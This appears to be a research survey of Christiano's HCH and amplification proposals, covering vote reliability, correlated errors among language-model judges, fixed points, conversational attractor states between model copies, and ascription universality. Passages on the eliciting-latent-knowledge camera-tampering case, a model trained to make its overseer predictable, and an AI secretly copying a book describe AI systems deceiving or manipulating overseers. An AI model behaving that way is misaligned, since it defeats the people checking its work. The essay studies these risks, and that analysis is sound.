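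If the correct answer appears with probability p and has a single rival, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong. Taking a single sample per step would almost certainly produce an error somewhere in a million steps. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three would give about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long chains can be made reliable with fairly few extra samples per step. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

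This is good evidence for part of Christiano's position. Copies can make mistakes often and still form a reliable system, provided the mistakes are random slips. Meyerson and colleagues had checked this beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, some errors tended to recur, even though the task was so uniform. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independence would predict, unless the researchers discarded the long and badly formatted answers.

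The result doesn't extend to disputed questions, mainly because the researchers supplied what people would dispute. They gave every call a correct strategy, and nobody had to decide how to split the task. They also knew the right move at each step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose the model and the number of votes accordingly. They describe the experiment as a test of execution rather than insight.

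Voting also works only if the correct answer is the one the copies are most likely to give. If they give it only 40% of the time, its chance of winning under the formula is 23% with a required lead of three votes and less than 2% with a lead of ten, so requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. For example, copies of an overseer with the usual intuition about the Monty Hall problem will most likely give the wrong answer when asked whether the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

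Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the agents choose the decomposition. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, and others voted on the proposals. The researchers call the early results on multiplying large numbers promising, but multiplication has rules that everyone accepts. On a disputed question, copies with a blind spot might vote for the split that keeps it hidden.

### How far models' mistakes overlap

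The half-shared example assumed a figure for the overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure it in real language models. They built on an existing measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

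Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). For the copies in the half-shared example, the figure would be 90.5%, which gives a score of about 0.47. A score of zero means no more overlap than chance, and a score of one means the models always succeed and fail together.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts agreement only when models choose the same option and accounts for the probability each model puts on every option. This makes CAPA better suited to finding shared misconceptions.

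They used it to study models as judges. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar the models were using a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to capable judges. When they controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

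This matters for approval training because a judge who shares the model's mistakes will reward them, much as Hugh promoted the successor who shared his flaw. The study doesn't control for everything similar models have in common, such as writing style, so shared beliefs may not explain the whole effect.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern using a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. As the paper acknowledges, this may be partly because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may prefer those. Even so, the shared errors would make a vote among these models less reliable, whatever their cause.

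Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap between models from the same developer, which suggests that mixing developers would help. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge which of two answers is better, found that judges from different developers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The results may differ because judging preferences is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions. The second paper proposes a filter that discounts agreement between judges with a history of shared errors. However, it relies on a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose between the filter and an ordinary vote, and HCH doesn't have such a set.

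*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, and the paper concludes that the group knew the answers but voting couldn't extract them. That conclusion is too generous, because if each question had four options, 15 people guessing independently would include a correct answer nearly 99% of the time. The comparison between the vote and the best model is more informative, because it shows the majority overruling a model that was right more often.

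All of these comparisons are between separately trained models. Copies of one overseer have the same memories and education, so they would presumably share even more of their mistakes.

A model trained on another's answers can sometimes avoid the other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Earlier work had shown that the student can outperform its supervisor, and they found that it gained more on tasks where the two differed more. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student already has knowledge that its supervisor lacks. Distillation might therefore correct some of the overseer's errors if the model has learned from other sources first. The models in the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification were trained from scratch, so they had no such knowledge, and the copies in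 HCH know only what the overseer knows.

### When another decomposition can expose the error

Copies that all know the same things can still use different methods, which was one of Christiano's early precautions. Suppose fifty copies use one method and all make the same mistakes on 10% of questions. Another copy uses a different method that is also wrong on 10% of questions, but independently of the first. It will be right on 90% of the questions that the fifty get wrong, and its disagreement will show that one of the methods has made a mistake.

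Disagreement among the copies shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. If the root settles it by a vote, the more common answer will win. In the Monty Hall problem, a root who asks five copies for their intuition and a sixth to work through the table will hear "one half" five times and "two thirds" once. He has to look at how each copy got its answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly argues that when language models' errors are correlated, a system should examine the structure and validity of the reasoning instead of counting answers. But a copy who examines the reasoning has the same mind as those who produced it, so he may not recognise a bad step.

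The overseer has a better chance if the new method breaks the question into steps that don't involve the mistaken intuition, as the Monty Hall table does. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano claimed that people can easily distribute any knowledge they can formalize, and that intuition mostly gets them to the same conclusions faster. He allowed that a skill learned through practice may be harder to recover. If Christiano is right, an overseer can check an intuition whenever he can state the question precisely enough to calculate the answer without it. Many disputed questions, such as which economic policy will work best, are not that precise.

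A precise calculation can't correct a false premise that both methods use. Suppose the overseer believes that the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. The car's location and the host's choice of door then have six equally likely combinations. Two of them would have revealed the car, which leaves four, and switching wins in two of those. The careful copy reports one half, like the copies who relied on intuition. His arithmetic is correct, so another table wouldn't help him. He needs to find out how the host chooses the door, and if no copy knows, the answer has to come from outside the tree.

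## 2018 to 2021: which answers satisfy the definition of HCH

The trees in the Monty Hall examples end in leaves, but Christiano's definition doesn't require leaves. If the consulting never ends, several sets of answers may satisfy the definition. Some may repeat the overseer's existing beliefs and others may contradict them, and the definition gives no way to choose between these sets.

### Tables that reproduce themselves

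A commenter in a later discussion of HCH described the definition in terms of lookup tables. Let M be the set of all possible messages, such as every text shorter than ten kilobytes. A table T gives one answer from M to each message in M. Put the overseer in a room with a message, let him look up as many answers in T as he likes, and record his reply. Doing this for every message, with the overseer in the same state each time, produces a second table, F(T). HCH is then a table that satisfies

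F(T) = T.

Mathematicians call such a table a fixed point of F.

The equation tests whether the answers agree with one another, not whether they are true. Suppose T gives the correct answer to every question. It is a fixed point only if the overseer, after looking up whatever he likes in T, always writes the correct answer himself. If he reads that switching doors wins two times in three and still writes "one half", F(T) differs from T, so the table of correct answers isn't HCH, though a table that contains his mistake might be.

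When paulfchristiano republished the definition in 2018, cousin_it asked what the fixed points would look like. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. In another, the copies in HCH might be convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. The second is harder to dismiss because it needs no mind control. Each copy trusts the copy he consulted, and he doesn't expect to see the proof because it supposedly can't be communicated.

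paulfchristiano agreed that specifying the person doesn't always specify HCH. Unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that no chain of consultations goes on for ever, "there is a class of solutions". If one of them is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, introduced the problem in 2021 with a scene from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan novel. Harry has a time machine and wants the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a slip of paper from his future self and later send one back. If the numbers he receives multiply to 181,429, he will copy them; otherwise, he will write the next pair to try. Only the right pair would be sent back unchanged, so he expects to receive it. Instead, the slip tells him not to mess with time, and he is so frightened that he copies the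 message and sends it back. The right pair was the plan's only fixed point among pairs of numbers, but Harry could receive any message, and he hadn't considered how he would react to one that wasn't a pair of numbers.

### Copies who repeat one another

For the question "Does switching doors improve the contestant's chances?", the overseer's unaided answer is "no" and the correct answer is "yes". If every copy passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, the overseer writes whichever answer the table contains. A table containing "yes" and a table containing "no" therefore both satisfy the equation, although the overseer knows the same things and follows the same rule in each case.

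A procedure that builds the table in rounds will reach one of the two, depending on where it starts. Let T₀ hold the overseer's unaided answers, and let Tₙ₊₁ = F(Tₙ). The first copy answers "no", and every later copy repeats it. The system's answer does match the overseer's here, but only because no copy does any work after the first round.

The results depend on the copies' habits. The last row below is for copies that already answer the three cases in the Monty Hall table correctly, as the overseer can without help.

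| What each copy does | Starting from "no" | Starting from "yes" | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the reply | no, no, no, … | yes, yes, yes, … | both |
| Writes the opposite of the reply | no, yes, no, … | yes, no, yes, … | neither |
| Asks about the three positions of the car | no, yes, yes, … | yes, yes, yes, … | "yes" only |

A little independent work can also remove the dependence on the starting answer. Suppose each copy works the puzzle out himself with probability c and otherwise repeats what he hears, and that working it out gives him "yes" with probability r. The chance of a "yes" then changes from round to round as

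pₙ₊₁ = cr + (1 − c)pₙ.

As long as c is above zero, the only value of p that stays the same from round to round is p = r. With c at 5% and r at 90%, a system that starts at "no" has a 46% chance of answering "yes" after 14 rounds and an 83% chance after 50, and it approaches 90%. With r at 10%, it approaches 10%. The starting answer doesn't affect the eventual result, but the system ends up exactly as reliable as one copy who works the puzzle out alone. Repeated training can similarly move a system towards what the learner brings to each round. The copies would have to divide the work to do better than a lone copy.

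### Questions that get smaller

To prevent endless recursion, Kennaway proposed that the overseer should consult the machine only about questions "smaller" than his own in a well-ordered sense. For example, each question's size could be a non-negative whole number.

This makes the solution unique. For a question of size 0, the overseer has nobody to consult, so he gives his unaided answer. For a question of size 1, he can consult only about questions of size 0, whose answers are already fixed, so he can give only one answer. The same reasoning applies to size 2, and so on. The overseer's unaided answers to questions of size 0 and his way of combining answers therefore determine his answers to all larger questions.

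The starting table makes no difference either. Applying F once gives every question of size 0 its entry in the unique solution, and applying F again does the same for questions of size 1. After n + 1 rounds, every entry up to size n matches the unique solution. The 2018 training loop could likewise start from random answers.

A copy needs some way to know how small his questions must be. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down a number showing how many times the original question had been subdivided, or the whole list of questions above the current one. With the list, a copy could notice that question A depended on B, B on C, and C on A. Copies could also report that they had made no progress, which is better than inventing an answer to keep the process moving.

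The simplest way to guarantee that the recursion ends is a countdown. The root writes "ten levels left" on his questions, each copy writes a lower number on the questions he asks, and a copy who receives zero must answer alone. The copies can then no longer believe in an incommunicable proof of God's existence just because each heard of it from another. Either a copy who answers alone must believe in it without help, or some copy must arrive at the belief while combining replies.

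But a countdown doesn't ensure that the overseer uses his levels well. If he passes the Monty Hall question on unchanged, the leaf will give the unaided answer, "no", and every copy above will repeat it. The countdown then makes the solution unique by eliminating "yes". If he instead splits the question by the position of the car, "yes" is the only solution. Well-founded queries therefore stop answers from depending only on one another, but they don't determine whether the result matches what the overseer believed.

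### Cycles and training

The commenter who described HCH in terms of tables also pointed out that applying F repeatedly must lead to a cycle. With N messages there are only Nᴺ possible tables, so some table must eventually recur. F always turns a given table into the same next table, so the sequence repeats from there. If the cycle contains only one table, that table is a fixed point. A cycle can also contain several tables, as when each copy writes the opposite of what he reads and the answer alternates forever.

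The guarantee has little practical use because the cycle may take extremely long to appear. If messages are 10,000 characters long and use an alphabet of 128 symbols, there are about 10²¹⁰⁷² possible messages and vastly more possible tables.

The commenter thought that training each round on a random mix of several earlier rounds would produce a stable distribution of answers. It would for the contrary copies, whose share of "yes" answers settles at one half if they read answers drawn equally from the last two rounds. But this is a poor substitute for a belief, since the system would keep answering "yes" and "no" equally often. Mixing changes nothing for copies who repeat what they hear, because every earlier answer is "no".

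Training might also favour one consistent answer over another for bad reasons. Steiner warned that a model trained to predict people might learn to produce outputs that make them predictable. Suppose an overseer writes "no" 99% of the time after reading "no" from the model, because it matches his intuition, but writes "yes" only 80% of the time after reading "yes". If training rewards the model for the effect its outputs have on later replies, the model scores 99% by answering "no" and 80% by answering "yes". Training then favours the overseer's existing belief because it makes his replies easier to predict. Steiner suggested that avoiding this might require expensive training data in which humans wrote a high fraction of the answers.

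### Messages that draw copies in

Steiner was less worried about multiple solutions, which a finite tree mostly avoids. He imagined perfect simulations of a person, each with about two weeks to answer one question, in a tree that was guaranteed to end. He thought some kinds of message might come to dominate even in that tree.

He defined an attractor as a fairly small set of messages such that reading one leads the person to write another from the same set. If a person does nothing unless prompted, the set containing only the empty message is an attractor. Very sad text might be another, if reading it reliably makes a person write more of it. An attractor could also be good, for example if reading careful answers leads a person to write careful answers.

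Attractors work differently for questions, which travel down the tree, than for answers, which travel up. Until a copy gets his first reply, only the question he received can influence what he asks, so the copies' first questions form a simple chain. The chain might loop, with a question about malaria vaccines leading to one about malaria drugs and back again. Even a chain that ends can keep a particular mood or framing throughout. Answers are harder to analyse, because a copy reading one also has his own question and perhaps other replies in front of him. Steiner doubted that any small set of replies could determine what he wrote regardless of the question.

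He therefore loosened the definition for answers to allow a probable attractor, which is a set that the next message is likely, but not certain, to stay in. A pattern with a 90% chance of surviving each level has a 35% chance of surviving ten. It can last indefinitely only if its chance of surviving each level approaches certainty fast enough. If the chances of losing it at successive levels are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has an even chance of lasting forever, but if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the copies will eventually lose it.

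To last, a pattern also has to be restored after errors, because people don't copy messages perfectly. Suppose a sequence of flashing lights brainwashes anyone who sees it into passing it on. If each copy of the person has a 5% chance of spoiling the sequence and nobody can restore it, it has only an 8% chance of surviving 50 levels. Now suppose the copies also lose a gloomy tone 5% of the time, but restore it in 80% of the cases where it has slipped, because what they read is still a little gloomy. In the long run, about 94% of messages will have the gloomy tone.

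The person who reads the damaged message also repairs it, so the pattern has to be something people already tend towards. Steiner concluded that the strongest attractors would look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". In a later exchange he compared them with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Attractors are easier to remove by changing the system, but they can turn up without an adversary because people already tend towards them.

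Steiner's guesses about what these attractors might be included:

- a way of framing the problem
- a convincing argument that the copies should be working on something else
- an emotional style
- a joke or conspiracy theory so appealing that people pass it on despite having resolved not to.

He called this pure speculation and didn't think most of these were bad in themselves. He worried that a pattern would last because it suited human psychology, whether or not it helped anyone reason well.

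Not all of these attractors favour the overseer's existing beliefs. A framing often does, as when a copy asks only about the two closed doors. But a conspiracy theory can lead the whole tree to a conclusion the overseer had never considered and would have rejected. Steiner's argument is therefore a warning both that HCH may fail to change the overseer's mind and, equally, that it may change it for bad reasons.

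### Philosophical luck

Steiner's argument about existing beliefs is more direct. Suppose HCH gets a question that requires progress in philosophy, and the person happens to be in an unproductive frame of mind. Every new copy starts in that same frame of mind. The root divides the question accordingly and then, Steiner expected, reads the replies "in line with their prior inclinations". People don't usually make much philosophical progress in two weeks, and Steiner had a gut feeling that the person's influence was too great for the tree ever to eliminate that person's errors.

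The overseer might anticipate this and ask his copies for arguments that could change his mind. But a wider search would also find more of the arguments that spread best among people like him. Steiner thought this significantly limited how deep or adventurous the search could be. HCH would then be highly subject to "philosophical luck", because its conclusions would depend on the outlook the overseer happened to start with.

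The argument is strongest for questions on which the overseer has no agreed way to check an argument. In philosophy, unlike in the Monty Hall problem, he may have only his sense of whether an argument is convincing, and the copies share that sense. Still, Steiner offers no example of someone who seriously tried to escape their frame and failed. One commenter agreed with Steiner's general worry but thought it was less important than a more ordinary problem, which is that HCH is basically a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at running those.

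### Whether human research has the same problem

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that if people could plausibly solve the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them would solve it too. If the imitation is doomed to end up in a strange attractor, she argued, "our own research is also doomed in the same way".

She considered how this argument might fail. The imitation might work differently from real researchers, who remember more than two weeks of their own work. Reliable imitation might be harder to build than some other solution. There might be too little time left for the imitation to do as well as researchers who started now. A hostile AI might also already exist and affect the data the imitation learned from. She later decided that this last danger was more serious than she had thought.

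Steiner agreed that a person's ordinary life could also be a process with probable attractors, but he saw three differences in HCH. It is a psychological "monoculture", in which every message passes between people with the same mind. Its messages carry far less information than a person keeps in his head from one day to the next. Each copy also has to return something that counts as an answer, which isn't required of the state of mind a person wakes up with. He expected the monoculture to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger, and the limits on messages to push the copies away from normal human behaviour.

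Kosoy didn't think the need for an answer was a real limit, because the copies decide what counts as an answer. The root could ask for the most useful thoughts he could come up with in a million iterations. The next copy would ask the same question with one iteration fewer, study the reply, and spend his remaining time improving it. The copy with only one iteration left would think and write down his ideas. If two weeks were too short to absorb the earlier work, each copy could have longer. She thought the copies would lose only some time and the intuitions they couldn't put into words.

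This arrangement is well-founded because the number of iterations always falls. Each copy can also correct the notes he receives. But if a mistaken assumption seems obviously true to the first copy, it may seem just as obvious to the next 999,999.

Kosoy proposed addressing the monoculture by putting several people in the tree. A model could learn to simulate a whole group, or the copies could communicate through something like a forum. She imagined including the entire community of researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Even a second person might help a lot. Suppose a framing has a 95% chance of surviving each time Hugh reads it, but only a 50% chance with a colleague who thinks differently. Over ten levels, it survives about 60% of the time if Hugh is at every level, and about 2% of the time if he and the colleague alternate.

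Steiner granted that these problems had fairly obvious solutions with actual imitations of humans, but he expected them to be harder to solve in a trained approximation. Kosoy proposed in response that the AI ask a real person whenever plausible hypotheses about that person disagreed. In her theoretical model, the AI would need to ask less and less often. This would make the imitation more faithful, but it would still have the person's framings.

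Kosoy's comparison is a good reply to the claim that HCH must fail because people have attractors, but it is less reassuring about whether HCH would move beyond the overseer's existing beliefs. Human researchers have overturned many of their own intuitions, but often because an experiment failed or a stranger objected. If HCH has neither experiments nor strangers, it lacks some of what made those reversals possible.

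### Language models that talk to their copies

Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on how easily emotions pass along a chain of people. Conversations between copies of a language model now provide related evidence.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported connecting two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and giving them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

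The state was less common when the model had a task, but in automated safety tests that gave it a specific job or role, the model still reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. A rule that stops consultation may therefore prevent some attractors by leaving them too little time to develop.

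In 2026 Anthropic ran 200 such conversations for each of several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none between models from the 4.5 generation onward. But 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the copies couldn't stop talking. In some conversations, the models began with a small task they had invented but abandoned it within a few turns. This fits Steiner's view that changing the system can easily remove an attractor, though the new models usually developed a different one.

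A loop can also form between different speakers. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, connected two models from different developers, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2. Neither had instructions, and each received only the other's latest text, of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). After 25 turns each, 35 of 50 conversations had collapsed into repetition. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local businesses the speaker liked to visit. All the runs paired the same two models, so they don't show whether two copies of one model would collapse sooner.

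These loops resemble Steiner's attractors, but they are weak evidence about what HCH would conclude. The models mostly had no question to answer. In Anthropic's conversations, each copy could also build on a long shared exchange, whereas a copy in HCH sees only his own question and the replies he asks for. A model's habits also come from its training, so a person may not share them. The results are more relevant to iterated amplification, where language models could replace the copies.

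Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, address the question about beliefs more directly. They had language models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and compared where the conversations ended. When models talked to their own copies, different models tended to end in different regions, even when nobody told them which side to take. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

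The repeated runs are better evidence for this than one of their measures, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The measure divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they treat any score above one as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance includes both models' spreads, so the score is always at least one. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score two, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

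After every turn, the models also rated their own position on a scale from one to five. When they weren't assigned sides, each model settled at its own level. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, for example, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. None of them became steadily more extreme. This is some evidence against entrenchment, but a position on a scale isn't the same as confidence, and the models received no new facts, so it's unclear whether they would have ignored them.

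Pairing different models often changed where they ended up, but the result was not a simple average of their usual endpoints. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, with zero meaning no movement and one meaning all the way. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Some movement would appear even without influence, because random variation in a model's usual endpoint tends to count as movement towards the partner. But behaviour also changed visibly. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more.

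This complicates Kosoy's proposal to put several people in one tree. A second person may overturn a framing that the first would have kept, but the more stubborn of the two may also impose their own. When Ko and Geiping assigned models opposing sides, several moved towards neutral positions, GPT models that were supposed to oppose a claim became more supportive of it, and Grok remained strongly supportive. The topics had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models that shifted were right to do so.

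## 2019 to 2021: whether amplified reasoning can overturn its starting beliefs

In 2019 Christiano described a condition, ascription universality, under which HCH would give up an intuition when the evidence went against it, as researchers often do. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any computation of comparable size. Its answers would have to differ from its overseer's opinion whenever a program of modest size provided good grounds for a different one.

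Christiano didn't claim to have proved that HCH has the property. He wanted to know whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that no team of humans, however large, could do. If there are, amplification will miss whatever they reveal.

### What a program can be said to believe

Christiano finds out what a system A believes by asking it. If A answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), he ascribes that belief to A. This method fails for a system that lies or doesn't speak the language, but it is good enough for an overseer who wants usable answers.

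Many computations can't answer questions in English, so he allowed other methods of ascribing beliefs to an arbitrary computation C. An observer might give C a chess position, assume it is trying to win, and infer from its move which side it expects to come out ahead. The observer might also notice that a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were composite, and conclude that the program knows it is prime. Different methods can ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and a universal system has to compete with all of them.

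The method for ascribing beliefs must not work out the answers itself. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who explained the idea in his *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question. It would answer "yes" if asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody should credit it with knowing that.

These indirect methods matter because a program may contain information that doesn't appear in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. If somebody tampers with the cameras, the predicted pictures may look fine even though the model has information that something is wrong. An overseer who sees only the pictures will keep believing that nothing is wrong.

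### When one set of beliefs dominates another

We shouldn't expect a better informed system to be more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact can make a particular belief less accurate. Suppose a die shows three, and someone who can't see it is truthfully told that it doesn't show one. Their probability that the number is even should rise from one half to three fifths, although the number is odd.

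Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from a stated point of view. Let 𝔼 stand for the expectations of the person making the comparison, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two sets he is comparing. X is any bounded quantity. For a claim, X can be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so that its expected value is the claim's probability. Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the two sets, such as "𝔼¹ puts X near 0.3 and 𝔼² puts it near 0.8". Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², from the point of view of 𝔼, if

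𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every such Φ. In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, his best estimate of X is his best guess at what 𝔼¹ estimates.

If he learns that 𝔼¹ is 0.3 and 𝔼² is 0.8, he should settle on 0.3. If the 0.8 would raise his estimate to 0.4, he must think that 𝔼² reflects something missing from 𝔼¹, and the condition fails. The condition holds only if he thinks 𝔼¹ already reflects everything useful in 𝔼².

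The observer also has to give up his own opinion, as the newsletter points out. If Φ is the fact that 𝔼¹ gives a claim a probability of 0.9, the right side of the equation is 0.9, so the left side must be too, even if the observer had put the claim at 0.01 a moment earlier. A system that mirrored him would usually fail this test against a program that knew more than he did, because it would still give his old estimate after the program's estimate had changed his mind.

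The condition also depends on how a system reached its beliefs. For example, computer scientists don't know whether two classes of problem, P and NP, are the same. If one short program prints that they are and another prints that they aren't, one of them is right, but neither gives any reason to believe its output, so a universal system can ignore both. Similarly, an observer might trust a program that calculates a number but distrust one that has the same number written into it.

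### A system for each computation

No fixed system can dominate every computation, since someone can always write a larger one. Christiano therefore considered a family of systems A[C], one for each computation C. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint, for example by inspecting a transcript of it. He hoped A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. The family is ascription universal, from the point of view of 𝔼, if for every C, A[C]'s answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

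This is a demanding standard. Shah imagines three programs that try to work out whether AI will cause a catastrophe, one by studying fixed-point theorems, another by studying neural networks and the third by predicting how democratic institutions will respond. A[C] has to match whatever each program justifiably concludes.

Universality would also be very useful to an overseer. In another of Shah's examples, an AI that is supposed to write original fiction copies from a single book. The overseer can't search every book ever written, but a universal overseer would know about the copying because the AI does.

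Hubinger raised the complication that a distilled model might store a long process of reasoning in its weights as something like a lookup table, which on its own gives little sign of why its entries are what they are. An overseer who dominated only the finished model could miss that reasoning. According to the newsletter, the overseer therefore needs to dominate the whole training process.

### How a tree could accept an axiom its overseer doubts

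Christiano's simplest example shows how HCH might meet this standard. C searches for a program that correctly answers past questions, then uses it on new ones. This program makes short deductions from the facts of each case and some axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Nobody in HCH needs to have thought of the axioms or believed them beforehand. If HCH can see the past questions and answers, it can follow the deductions and work out how probable the axioms make those answers. If the axioms make the answers much more probable than the alternatives do, the axioms become more probable by Bayes' rule, and HCH can accept what follows from them.

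The Monty Hall problem provides a case with numbers. The careful copy who calculated "one half" did so because he thought the host opened one of the other two doors at random. Let him give only a 1% probability to the axiom that the host always avoids the car. He now sees records of 25 past games, and the host revealed a goat in all of them. A host who avoids the car always reveals a goat. A host who chooses at random reveals the car in a third of games, so he reveals a goat with probability ⅔. Each game therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the axiom by 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the result is

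(1/99) × 1.5²⁵ ≈ 255.

He now gives the axiom a probability of about 99.6%, and using his own method of counting cases, he finds that switching wins two times in three.

A tree could give each game to a different copy, who would estimate how likely the host's action was under each theory. The root would then only have to multiply the answers. A copy who finds the axiom absurd can still say what it predicts, just as he could fill in a row of the Monty Hall table while believing that switching makes no difference.

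Even an overseer who started with odds of a trillion to one against the axiom would consider it more likely than not after 69 games. Only an overseer who gave it a starting probability of exactly zero could never change their mind.

But the copies must know what each theory predicts. If they all wrongly assumed that a host choosing at random would never reveal the car, they would judge every game equally likely under both theories, and a million games would not change their odds. They also need the records and the axiom. In Christiano's example, the records come from outside and C's search finds the axiom. A tree with nothing but copies of the overseer has only the records he remembers and the axioms he can think up. This argument answers the charge of mirroring for HCH with access to evidence and other programs' ideas, but it is a much weaker answer for HCH on its own.

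### Methods that work for no known reason

In a harder example, the successful program simulates a physical situation and reads its answer from the result. If it simulates Alice and Bob in a room, atom by atom, a reasonable observer might say that the program has beliefs about them, although it represents only atoms. HCH would need a bridging hypothesis, a guess about which arrangements of atoms correspond to which facts about people. It could test the guess by checking whether it explained facts about Alice and Bob that HCH already knew.

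Christiano also invented a deliberately alien forecaster. It constructs a matrix that corresponds, in a way nobody has written down, to a list of uncertain claims. Among the matrices that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the one with the largest determinant and reads its forecast from one corner. There is an argument for why this might work, but he didn't expect HCH to find it, and he doubted that every good method had such an argument.

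HCH could fairly easily learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good. The hard part is interpreting the rest of the table and deciding whether to believe it. Christiano hoped that the correct interpretation would explain both why the numbers follow the rules and why the forecasts come true. A careful Bayesian would prefer it to an account that treated one of these as a coincidence. He described this as speculative, and he had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning to apply to it.

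He was more hopeful about programs that design other programs. If HCH understands why one program predicts that its successor will work, HCH has a reason to trust the successor and can start studying it with more information.

If any of this succeeded, the overseer might come to rely on a way of reasoning he would once have dismissed. He would do so because he already considered a record of successful predictions good evidence. Someone who gave no weight to a forecaster's record would have no reason to use the table.

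### Universal from whose point of view

Christiano conceded that universality depends heavily on the point of view, 𝔼, used to judge it. If 𝔼 includes some fact, a universal system must know that fact too. A system whose answers depend on Alice's judgment can't be universal from Paul's perspective unless Paul thinks Alice knows everything he does. By the same reasoning, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, conclude that it doesn't.

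The last of the four claims about HCH, that it can change its answers but not its standards of evidence, therefore holds, at least for any system that passes the test. A system that reasoned by a better standard would fail if 𝔼 couldn't see that the standard was better, however accurate its answers were. Mirroring doesn't follow, because 𝔼 has to defer to the system on the questions where they disagree. 𝔼 also doesn't need to have followed the argument for each answer, and may accept a conclusion only because he trusts the process that produced it.

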